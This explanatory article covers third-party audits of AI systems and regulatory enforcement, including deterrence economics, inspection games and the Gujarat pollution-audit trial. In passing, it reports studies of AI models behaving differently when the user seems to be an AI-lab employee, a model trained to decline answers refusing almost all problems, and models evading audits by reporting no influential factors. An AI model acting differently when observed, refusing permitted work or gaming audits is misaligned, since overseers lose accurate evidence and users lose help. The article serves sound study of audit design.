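# Third-Party Audits of AI Systems and Regulatory Enforcement

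## What audits check and what regulators can punish

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body outside the company checks the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports its conclusion. In regulatory enforcement, public authorities penalize companies that break the rules, mostly through fines and court orders. Governments have begun to apply both to artificial intelligence because users, business customers, insurers and regulators mostly have to take a developer's word for how safe its system is. Publishing more documents solves only part of that problem because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

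An auditor gathers and reports evidence, but Diakopoulos stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that this information does not guarantee accountability, because others still have to understand it and act on it. A regulator can fine a company that lied, but must first discover the lie.

The vocabulary for third-party checks of AI is unsettled. Six large US companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their accord, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under "third-party assessment".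 *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks of the technology and "assurance" for those checks together with checks of a company's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The ambiguity matters once a law depends on the word, because "an outside firm audited our model" could describe an afternoon of test questions or months of interviews.

### One claim and five kinds of check

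Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a dangerous task, such as culturing a pathogen. This is a safety claim, a statement that a developer makes, and other people rely on, about a system's risks, test results or safeguards. Someone who doubts the claim could check the test result (whether the tests really gave 99%), the test method (whether the tests were good), the deployed safeguard (whether the product on sale behaves like the tested model) or the company's internal controls (its procedures for deciding who tests, who signs off and what happens to bad results).

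| Check | Who carries it out | What it examines in the 99% example | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer or an outsider | The model's answers to a set of dangerous requests | A measurement, such as a refusal rate |
| Internal review | The developer's staff, or a consultant under its control | Result, method, safeguard or controls, as management decides | A finding for management |
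| Third-party audit | An outside body | The result and the method; with enough access, also the live safeguard and the controls | A reported conclusion against stated criteria |
| Certification | An outside body | Whether the model, or the way the company tests it, meets a set standard | A certificate, which the issuer can suspend or withdraw |
| Government inspection | A regulator or its agents | Whatever the law covers, including company records | A finding that can lead to an order or a penalty |

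An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a tester might send it 1,000 of them and have a person or a second model mark each answer as a refusal or as help. If 990 are marked as refusals, the refusal rate is 99% for those requests and that way of marking. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure such results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Even a correct 99% can mislead, because if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

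An audit checks whether a claim should be believed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that sets the vocabulary for such checks, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far specified requirements are met. Those requirements have to exist before the audit begins. An evaluation can supply some of the evidence, and the auditor may run one or check someone else's.

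The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable ("frontier") models, describes several procedures that apply to the example. To check the result, an assessor repeats the test with the same requests and scoring, which can expose plain errors or a model whose answers change with tiny changes in wording. To check the method, the assessor judges whether the 1,000 requests resembled what a malicious user would write or were blunt questions that almost any model would refuse, and whether the scoring counted partial answers as refusals. This doesn't require rerunning the test, but it will miss mistakes in how the developer ran it. The Forum also describes holistic reviews, which examine the reasoning from evidence to decision, including whether a 99% refusal rate, even if accurate, supports the conclusion that the model is safe to release.

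To test the deployed safeguard, an assessor needs to attack the live product with methods the assessor chooses. The company's own figure is not a reliable substitute, because staff could measure a slightly higher refusal rate than the public encounters. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

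An auditor cannot tell from a model's answers how a company's internal controls worked, such as whether the team ran a test six times and published the best run, or whether anyone objected. Brundage and colleagues list material that could show this, including approval emails, decision logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, since an auditor can test one model rigorously and still learn little about the company's conduct.

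In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and finds it "pretty weird" that so much writing on AI audits, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflates them. A team that tries to break a safeguard is generating facts, while the evaluation group METR was analysing evidence when it reviewed the AI company Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The two jobs require different skills, and Buck sees little benefit in having one organisation do both. But a regulator bringing a case over a false claim about a model's refusal rate needs both the true rate and an argument that the published statement conflicts with it.

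Internal reviews can draw on the people who built the system and understand it best, but the reviewers can come under pressure from the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams may have to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a release date. Hiring a consultant does not remove this conflict. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a check by an outside body that acts for the company and under its control is still a first-party check, the same category as a check by the company itself.

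Certification adds a formal statement to a check. ISO/IEC use "declaration" for a company's own statement that it meets a requirement, and reserve "certification" for a third party's statement. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that the certifier is competent and impartial. None of these statements is by itself a legal guarantee. A certificate for the 99% figure would need a standard that fixes which requests to use and how to score them, and such standards are underdeveloped for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns that certifying the processes auditors use could imply a consensus that does not exist. Developers also keep changing their models, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

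A government inspection checks whether a system complies with the rules of the place where it operates, which is roughly how the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes "regulatory inspection". Unlike private audits, inspections have legal force, so depending on the statute, an inspector can demand records that a private auditor has to negotiate for. But Brundage and colleagues note that governments seldom audit companies directly. They argue that private auditors can pay higher salaries, grow faster and make politically motivated investigations less likely.

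A third party is a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a testing firm that the developer hires can be a third party if it is independent. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls the same firm a second party because it works under contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. A third party's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can dismiss it.

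### Three things a regulator can punish

A regulator can punish a false statement with a public sanction called a false-claim penalty. If a developer publishes a test result of 99% when its tests gave 91%, it has committed the offence even if no one ever misuses the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains a rule of this type, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises as a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

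A regulator can also punish the breach of a procedural duty, such as failing to file a report or hold a required audit. SB 53 also imposes such duties, including notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. A company can breach one of these duties even if the 99% figure is accurate. A missing audit report is easy to prove because the agency knows whether it received one. Failure to report an incident is much harder to prove when nobody outside the company knows the incident happened. But a company can satisfy procedural rules with a poor audit as easily as with a good one, unless the law specifies what the audit must contain.

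The law can also penalize the harm itself. Suppose one request in the remaining 1% succeeds and people die. Even if the developer told the truth and filed every report, it may still owe damages or face prosecution under other law, such as the law of negligence. *California SB 53* (2025) gives a sense of the scale legislators have in mind, defining catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Penalties for harm address what people care about most, but they come after the event, and somebody has to prove that the model contributed to it.

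An auditor can check whether a statement is true, the law can require an audit, and after an accident the auditor's file can be used as evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect that a favourable audit could help a developer show in court that it followed good practice.

### Why the proof sits inside the company

If an outside researcher sends 1,000 requests of her own to the public product and counts 970 refusals, she has a good reason to investigate. But her result does not establish what the developer's own test showed, so it does not prove that the developer lied. The developer could answer that she used different requests, marked the answers more strictly or tested a later version of the model. Chance also accounts for some of the gap between any two tests. A count of 990 refusals in 1,000, for example, fits a true rate anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

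An investigator needs the original requests, the scoring rules, the logs of the model's answers, the exact version tested, and any runs the company left out. Omitted runs are the hardest to check for, because an auditor can confirm that the records provided are genuine and still not know whether any are missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

A penalty may also depend on what the company believed. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the bill exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer that misread its own data in an understandable way could escape a penalty. To show that the exemption doesn't apply, a regulator would need internal messages or testimony, such as an email in which an engineer warned that the figure was wrong.

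*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurer that advertises "the fairest rates possible" thanks to its AI. Customers complain, and an auditor who submits test applications finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. A patient outsider might have found the same thing, but the auditor needs access to the insurer's systems to find the cause, which is old accident data from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas. The audit then shows an unfair outcome and explains it, but doesn't show whether the insurer knew its slogan was false.

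Evidence from inside a company can come from auditors or whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who take concerns about catastrophic danger or violations to the state's Attorney General, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Regulators and parties to a lawsuit can also sometimes compel companies to hand over documents. Companies have reasons to resist all of this, some of them legitimate. The UK government found that firms under audit may withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality, or because they fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. Documents alone are also not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

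What the auditor passes on matters just as much. Buck describes reports whose conclusions rest on facts the reader never sees. Such a report may reassure a customer, but it gives a regulator very little to prove a violation with. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a shortened version while the full one goes to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. A law that requires only the public summary leaves most of the evidence with the company.

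### Complements and substitutes

Two tools are complements if using more of one increases the effect of adding more of the other, and substitutes if using more of one lets a regulator use less of the other for the same result. Suppose the fine for publishing a false refusal rate is $1 million, and the state catches and proves one such lie in fifty. A company that weighs the odds faces an average fine of $20,000 per lie, and doubling the fine adds only another $20,000. If audits raise the chance of proof to one in two, doubling the fine adds $500,000. Audits and fines are complements in this example because audits make raising the fine far more effective.

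The same figures also show that audits can substitute for larger fines. With audits, a $1 million fine produces an average cost of $500,000. Without them, the state would need a $25 million fine to produce the same average cost. Audits and fines can therefore be both complements and substitutes. Which effect matters more depends on assumptions that anyone building a formal model has to state, such as whether auditors report what they find.

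*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of AI providers and the firms that build on their models, finds that auditing and fines both raise investment in safety without extra public money, but reduce the profits from adopting AI and so might slow its adoption. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a report by a US government agency, favoured mandatory independent evaluations where warranted, as a check on false claims. It also acknowledged the objections that standards were scarce and that costs would fall especially on smaller businesses. Compulsory audits waste money if heavy fines alone would keep developers honest, but such fines achieve little on their own if nobody can prove a lie without an audit.

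Governments and companies have by now combined the two tools in enough ways to compare them, and the comparison turns on four questions:

- Do audits and penalties reinforce each other, or does one take the place of the other?
- What do the rules require of auditors and companies in practice?
- How much does it cost to verify a claim such as the 99% figure, and how much confidence does the money buy?
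- Which combinations work, and in which settings?

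## When audits and penalties reinforce or replace each other in theory

### How large the fine has to be

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, began the modern economic analysis of law enforcement by assuming that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit (economists call this being risk neutral), the assumption leads to a short condition. Let G be the company's gain from a false safety claim, F the fine, and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that a regulator discovers the false claim and proves it. The fine deters the company if

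p × F ≥ G

Suppose a developer falsely claims a 99% refusal rate and wins a contract worth $20 million in profit. If the regulator detects one such claim in ten, the fine must reach $200 million to deter it. If audits raise the probability of detection, p, to 0.6, a fine of about $33 million is enough. A $1 million cap on fines, roughly the level in some of the state laws covered later, fails even if the regulator catches every false claim, because the company still keeps $19 million after paying the fine.

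That last result depends on the company keeping its gain. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing firms that customise AI models for clients, assumes instead that a company that cheats keeps the gain only if the violation goes undetected. To deter cheating, the fine then has to exceed G × (1 − p)/p, which is $180 million at p = 0.1 and about $13 million at p = 0.6. Even a $1 million fine is enough if p is above roughly 95%. A law that makes companies hand back the proceeds of a false claim can therefore matter more than a higher cap on fines.

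Becker's condition also explains why audits and fines can be both substitutes and complements. Doubling p lets the regulator halve F, but each extra dollar of fine adds p dollars to the average cost of lying, so a higher p makes raising the fine more effective. This stops once every company is deterred. If many companies' gains from lying range evenly from zero to $40 million and the fine is $60 million, adding $10 million to the fine deters another 2.5% of the companies at p = 0.1 and the last 10% at p = 0.6. At p = 0.7, the original fine already deters them all, so the increase has no effect.

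Detection costs money, while a fine moves money from the company to the state. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to push p towards zero and raise F to compensate. Taken literally, this is an argument against auditing anybody, but Becker gave reasons not to take it literally. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, in which case a larger F lowers p. Some offenders also respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The estimates Becker cites for seven US felonies usually showed this pattern, although they are weak evidence about AI companies. He also noted that when a government chooses both p and F, the best values often rise together, since a more harmful offence justifies more detection as well as a larger penalty.

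How far an audit raises p depends on what the auditor examines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching one particular deficiency is 0.32 in a single audit and 0.686 over three annual audits. For the $20 million claim, the fine would need to be about $63 million with one audit and $29 million with three. But the three-year figure assumes the audits are independent, and an auditor whose method misses something in the first year will probably miss it again in the third.

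### The inspection game and the paradox of penalties

So far p has been fixed. In practice, somebody decides whether to inspect, and that decision may change when the fine changes. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an inspector and a company each choose without seeing the other's choice.

Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $0.3 million and exposes a false claim 60% of the time. Exposing one is worth $5 million to the regulator in prevented harm and reputation, regardless of the fine, which goes to the treasury. The company gains $20 million from a false claim and pays $100 million if the regulator exposes it.

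No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the regulator never inspects, the company lies. If the company always lies, the regulator always inspects, and then the company stops, because it would pay $60 million on average for a gain of $20 million. Once the company is honest, inspections are a waste of money and the regulator drops them. The only equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, has both sides acting unpredictably:

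- The regulator inspects a share q of claims that leaves the company with nothing to gain or lose by lying: q × 0.6 × $100 million = $20 million, so q is one third.
- Companies make false claims at a rate v that leaves the regulator with nothing to gain or lose by inspecting: v × 0.6 × $5 million = $0.3 million, so v is 10%.

If the fine doubles to $200 million, the share of claims inspected falls to one sixth, but the rate of false claims stays at 10%. The fine enters only the company's calculation, which in equilibrium determines how often the regulator inspects. The rate of false claims depends on the regulator's calculation, which includes only the cost of inspecting, the chance that an inspection succeeds and the value of catching a false claim.

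The paradox of penalties is that raising a penalty can reduce policing without reducing crime. Tsebelis (1990) proposed it in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, using a game between criminals and the police to challenge Becker's approach. If Tsebelis is right, a legislature that raises fines for false safety claims mostly reduces how much its regulator inspects.

The result depends on several conditions, most of which critics have disputed. The first is that the fine must be large enough for inspections to deter lying. In the example, a fine below about $33 million leaves lying profitable even under constant inspection. Raising a $1 million cap to $100 million would therefore cut false claims from 100% to 10%, while raising it from $100 million to $200 million would not reduce them further. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, proves more generally that small changes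 in fines do not affect the offender's behaviour, but large ones can move the game to a different equilibrium.

The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a version in which the inspector keeps the fine. The violation rate is c/(λ(l + f)), where c is the cost of inspecting, λ the chance that an inspection succeeds, l the criminal profit and f the fine. The rate now falls as the fine rises, because a larger fine makes inspecting more profitable. Few governments would want to pay a safety regulator this way, since the regulator would also profit from weak accusations.

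Franckx describes two further objections by the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen. They argued that police and criminals choose how much to do, not just whether to act, and that the paradox disappears when both can adjust by small amounts. They also argued that police can announce a policy and stick to it. Tsebelis (1993) replied in *Penalty and Crime* with two richer models that reproduced the original result. The dispute has continued for decades, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) challenges the paradox using evolutionary game theory.

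*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments and reports that higher punishments do reduce inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than it predicts. Real regulators probably inspect somewhat less when fines rise, but not enough to cancel the fines' whole effect.

### Why a required audit escapes the paradox

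The paradox depends on the regulator being free to stop inspecting, and a statute that requires an audit removes that freedom. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this kind of commitment "leadership", meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side chooses. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that an inspector who does this follows the same random schedule as in the game without commitment, but the other side now obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

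In the running example, if the fine is $100 million, a regulator bound to inspect slightly more than a third of all claims makes lying unprofitable. False claims fall from 10% to zero, and the regulator spends almost the same on inspections as before. Without a binding rule, it could not sustain this rate, because once every company is honest, each inspection costs $0.3 million and finds no false claims.

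| Who decides on inspections | Result with a $100 million fine | Result with a $200 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that values each catch at $5 million | 33% of claims inspected, 10% false | 17% inspected, 10% false |
| A regulator that keeps the fine | 33% inspected, 0.5% false | 17% inspected, 0.25% false |
| A statute that requires an audit of every claim | 100% inspected, none false | 100% inspected, none false |

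The required audit still works only if the fine is large enough. With fines capped at $1 million, every company in the example would lie even if it were audited constantly.

A statute can also require an audit more easily than it can require a thorough one. An auditor who expects to find nothing has a reason to read fewer logs and interview fewer people, so the inspection game recurs within the audit and the 60% chance of exposing a false claim falls. Agarwal and colleagues cite a model of AI auditing markets, by Bova and co-authors, that finds that incentives for vigilance decline. They also cite an economist's remedy of occasionally testing the monitor with a planted violation. A regulator could do this by slipping a falsified test record into the files and checking whether the auditor reports it.

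Timing creates another weakness. Von Stengel's result holds only while inspections remain, so inspections no longer deter a company that knows it has had its one visit of the year. An audit can avoid this by examining records from the whole period rather than testing only the current model.

### Which claims to audit

Auditing every claim is expensive, and some claims hardly need it, as Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification shows. In the model, a borrower knows how well a project went, and the lender can find out only by paying for an investigation. If the lender cannot investigate at random, the cheapest arrangement resembles an ordinary loan with bankruptcy proceedings, in which the borrower owes a fixed repayment and the lender investigates only when the borrower reports too little money to make it. A borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain from lying about how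 much money is left.

Safety claims deserve the most scrutiny when they benefit the developer making them. A developer that wins a contract by reporting a 99% refusal rate might have made the number up, but one that admits to a rate of 80% probably did not.

Later work showed that random checks can cost even less. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that commits in advance to a probability of auditing each kind of report. To reduce the value of a false report to some level u, the agency audits it with probability (payment − u)/penalty. To make lying worth nothing, the agency sets u to zero, so the probability is the payment divided by the penalty, which is Becker's condition applied to each report separately. With a $100 million penalty, a claim that pays $20 million needs a 20% chance of audit, and one that pays $5 million needs a 5% chance.

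In this model, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency worse off, contrary to what Tsebelis's paradox would suggest, because the agency commits to its audit policy in advance. Das and colleagues also assume that an audit always exposes a false report and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so their result does not apply where a statute caps the fine below the gain.

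They report that China's export control authority avoids such a cap by setting fines at five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If a fine is always ten times the gain, a detection probability of 0.1 deters small and large offenders alike, and the legislature does not need to guess how much a false claim will earn.

### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

Audits and penalties for false claims both apply before anyone is hurt, whereas liability makes the responsible company pay after an accident. Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four considerations for choosing between them.

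Two of them favour liability. Companies often know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use that knowledge. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

The other two favour regulation. A company cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets, so a developer with $50 million stands to lose the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion one. And some injurers never face a successful lawsuit, because the harm has many possible causes, appears years later, or is spread so thinly across victims that nobody sues.

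Frontier AI scores high on all of these except perhaps administrative cost. Developers know far more than regulators do, which argues for liability. The worst accidents could exceed any company's assets, and it would be hard to prove that one model's answer contributed to an attack, which argues for rules set beforehand. Shavell concluded that such mixed cases call for both liability and rules. Audits can also reduce the regulator's disadvantage in knowledge, a role his comparison leaves out.

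In their 1990 paper *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson asked whether liability and safety regulation are substitutes or complements. They focused on uncertainty about what a court will count as negligent. A company that doesn't know the standard may take too much care to avoid being found negligent, or too little because a court might excuse it anyway. A minimum safety rule corrects the second mistake by ruling out the lowest levels of care, but it doesn't reduce excessive caution.

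They also found that when liability operates alongside the rule, the best minimum is lower than the level of care society wants. The rule makes the careless take more care, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the others higher. The assumption of legal uncertainty fits AI well, since courts have had few chances to decide what a careful developer does. If the argument carries over to audits, a required audit backed by liability could set a fairly modest standard. A modest standard would not be enough if passing the audit also shielded the company from lawsuits, as in some proposals covered later, because the standard alone would then have to ensure enough care.

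### How the combination can backfire

Auditors miss some false claims and wrongly flag some true ones. Suppose an audit flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the audit flags 60 false claims and 90 true ones, so most of the accused companies told the truth. If deterrence reduces the number of false claims to 20, the audit flags 12 false claims and 98 true ones, so an even larger share of the accused companies told the truth.

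If regulators fine every company that an audit flags, they will fine some honest companies, which makes honesty less advantageous. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the rates at which audits flag dishonest and honest companies. The fine needed to deter a $20 million gain therefore rises from about $33 million to $40 million, and an honest company would pay $4 million on average. Regulators can reduce this cost by investigating flagged companies and fining them only after finding further proof, but this is slower.

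In the game studied by Agarwal and colleagues, the equilibrium rate of honesty falls when the auditor loses more by challenging an honest answer, because the auditor then needs to expect more misconduct before an audit is worthwhile. Deterrence can still work when inspections produce false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for them and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure in advance leads to legal behaviour.

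If a developer has only $50 million, a fine of $200 million deters it no more than a fine of $50 million. Deterring a violation that would gain it $20 million therefore requires a detection probability p of at least 0.4. Once the fine reaches the company's total assets, fines can no longer substitute for audits, because a larger fine cannot make up for weaker detection. If the gain exceeds everything the company owns, even certain detection will not deter it, and the state needs another sanction, such as an order to withdraw the model.

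A larger fine makes an auditor's silence more valuable to the company being audited. Suppose the fine is $100 million, and a regulator re-examines one audit in ten and always finds what the auditor hid. If an auditor caught the company lying, the company would pay up to $90 million for silence, because silence would cut its expected fine from $100 million to $10 million. The auditor would refuse that offer only if it stood to lose at least $900 million from being exposed. If the regulator re-examined half of all audits, the company would offer at most $50 million, and a potential loss of $100 million would be enough to keep the auditor honest.

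Under the auditee-pays model, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor, the prospect of next year's contract can have the same effect as an outright bribe, which is rare. The pollution audits in Gujarat provide field evidence of the problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) separates detecting a fault from disclosing it. Its model sets the chance that an auditor reports a fault it has found at 0.6, 0.9 or 1.0, depending on how independent the auditor is, and gives no credit where auditor and audited are the same. These values are assumed, but they illustrate how much underreporting can raise the necessary fine. If an auditor detects 60% of false claims and reports 60% of those, p is 0.36, and the fine rises from $33 million to about $56 million.

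A company that fears a fine for a false number can make a vaguer claim instead. Suppose the false 99% figure earns $20 million before any fine and has a 0.6 probability of detection. The phrase "industry-leading safeguards" earns only $12 million, but a regulator could prove it misleading only 5% of the time. With a $10 million fine, the false figure earns more after expected fines, $14 million against $11.5 million. Above a fine of about $14.5 million, the phrase earns more, and it stays profitable until the fine reaches $240 million. A regulator that raised the fine from $10 million to $100 million would see false figures disappear and might count this as success, although customers would know less than before.

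Honest companies can also end up choosing the vague phrase. With a 10% rate of false accusations and a $100 million fine, a true 99% figure is worth $10 million after expected fines, while the vague phrase is worth $12 million. An auditor then has little to check, so the larger fine has made the audit less useful.

Experiments with AI models show a similar retreat. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on programming problems and gave it a small reward for declining to answer, it declined 97.5% of the time. Its rate of wrong answers fell to 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of the problems. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses models that report which factors influenced their answers. If auditors concentrate on the factors a model calls important, the model can avoid audits by calling nothing important. Rewarding it for each factor it reports removes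 this incentive, but encourages it to exaggerate the importance of factors that had no influence.

Another response is to penalize vagueness. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one AI agent propose trades and another approve them. In ambiguous cases, the approving agent rejected proposals that lacked specific, checkable claims, such as whether a risk figure was within a limit. Approvals fell sharply when the proposing agent had no way to make such claims and recovered when it did, while bad approvals stayed rare. The ambiguous trades all complied with the rules, so rejecting those without such claims blocked legitimate trades. A safety law could avoid some of these wrongful rejections by specifying which figures developers must publish and which tests must produce them, but this would require agreed testing standards, which AI still mostly lacks.

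### What models of AI auditing assume

Recent models apply these older ideas to AI, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they treat enforcement. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce the paradox of penalties for a pair of AI models, one solving problems and the other auditing the answers. They also show that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so the two AI models need not settle into it. To address this, they continually adjusted both models' rewards during training, which cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. A legislature cannot change penalties every few minutes, as a training program can, but it could let a regulator revise audit rates and fines within limits.

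*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models checks on whether AI companies delete the influence of a person's data when the law requires it. The auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, weighing revenue from fines against the cost of auditing. This resembles the case that Kolokoltsov and colleagues study, in which the inspector profits from the fine, so the results would apply poorly to an auditor paid a flat fee. A company that is caught loses more than the fine, because it must then delete the data properly and accept a less useful model.

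In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor re-runs a sample of recorded training work. Checking 10 of 200 records at random catches a single bad record only 5% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain to deter cheating. With ten bad records, the required multiple drops to 1.45. Smaller lies therefore require larger penalties relative to the gain. These ratios assume that someone can collect the penalty, and the experiments did not include a payment system or measure deterrence.

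Two models give different results on whether weak rules do harm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the maker of a general AI model may lower its safety to a weak legal minimum when it would have chosen a higher level with no rule. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, minimum safety levels never reduce total investment in safety, though very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. Nikita Tsoy, who wrote the second paper, attributes the difference to the earlier model, which simplifies costs and does not model competition and bargaining directly.

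Tsoy's more favourable result assumes perfect enforcement, in which a regulator can run a proper audit at a fixed administrative cost and back it with sufficiently large fines. This means p × F is already at least G. If the gain is $20 million and fines are capped at $1 million, even the most thorough audit cannot meet that condition. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice.

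## Pollution audits in Gujarat and company audits in the United States

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how often auditors hide what they find, which had to be assumed in the models above. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

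### How Gujarat's audits worked before the trial

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

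In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that stayed under the old system during the trial paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits on the grounds that the regulator ignored them, but lost the case.

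### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
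- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, half the time within ten days. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, including 73% that were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

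Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported about 85%. The new rules cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, reducing false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, audits revealed about 35% of the readings over the limit under the old rules and about 86% under the new ones. Few studies of any audit system allow such a direct estimate of the detection probability.

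Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement seems to have come from better incentives rather than better firms.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference came from a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

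The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this small rise to the regulator reserving severe penalties mostly for extreme polluters. Fewer than 10% of cases led to a closure notice or an electricity cutoff when a plant's pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore mostly changed the behaviour of plants that risked a serious penalty. This supports the view that audits and penalties each work better with the other, but the trial varied only the audits, so the role of penalties is inferred from which plants cleaned up.

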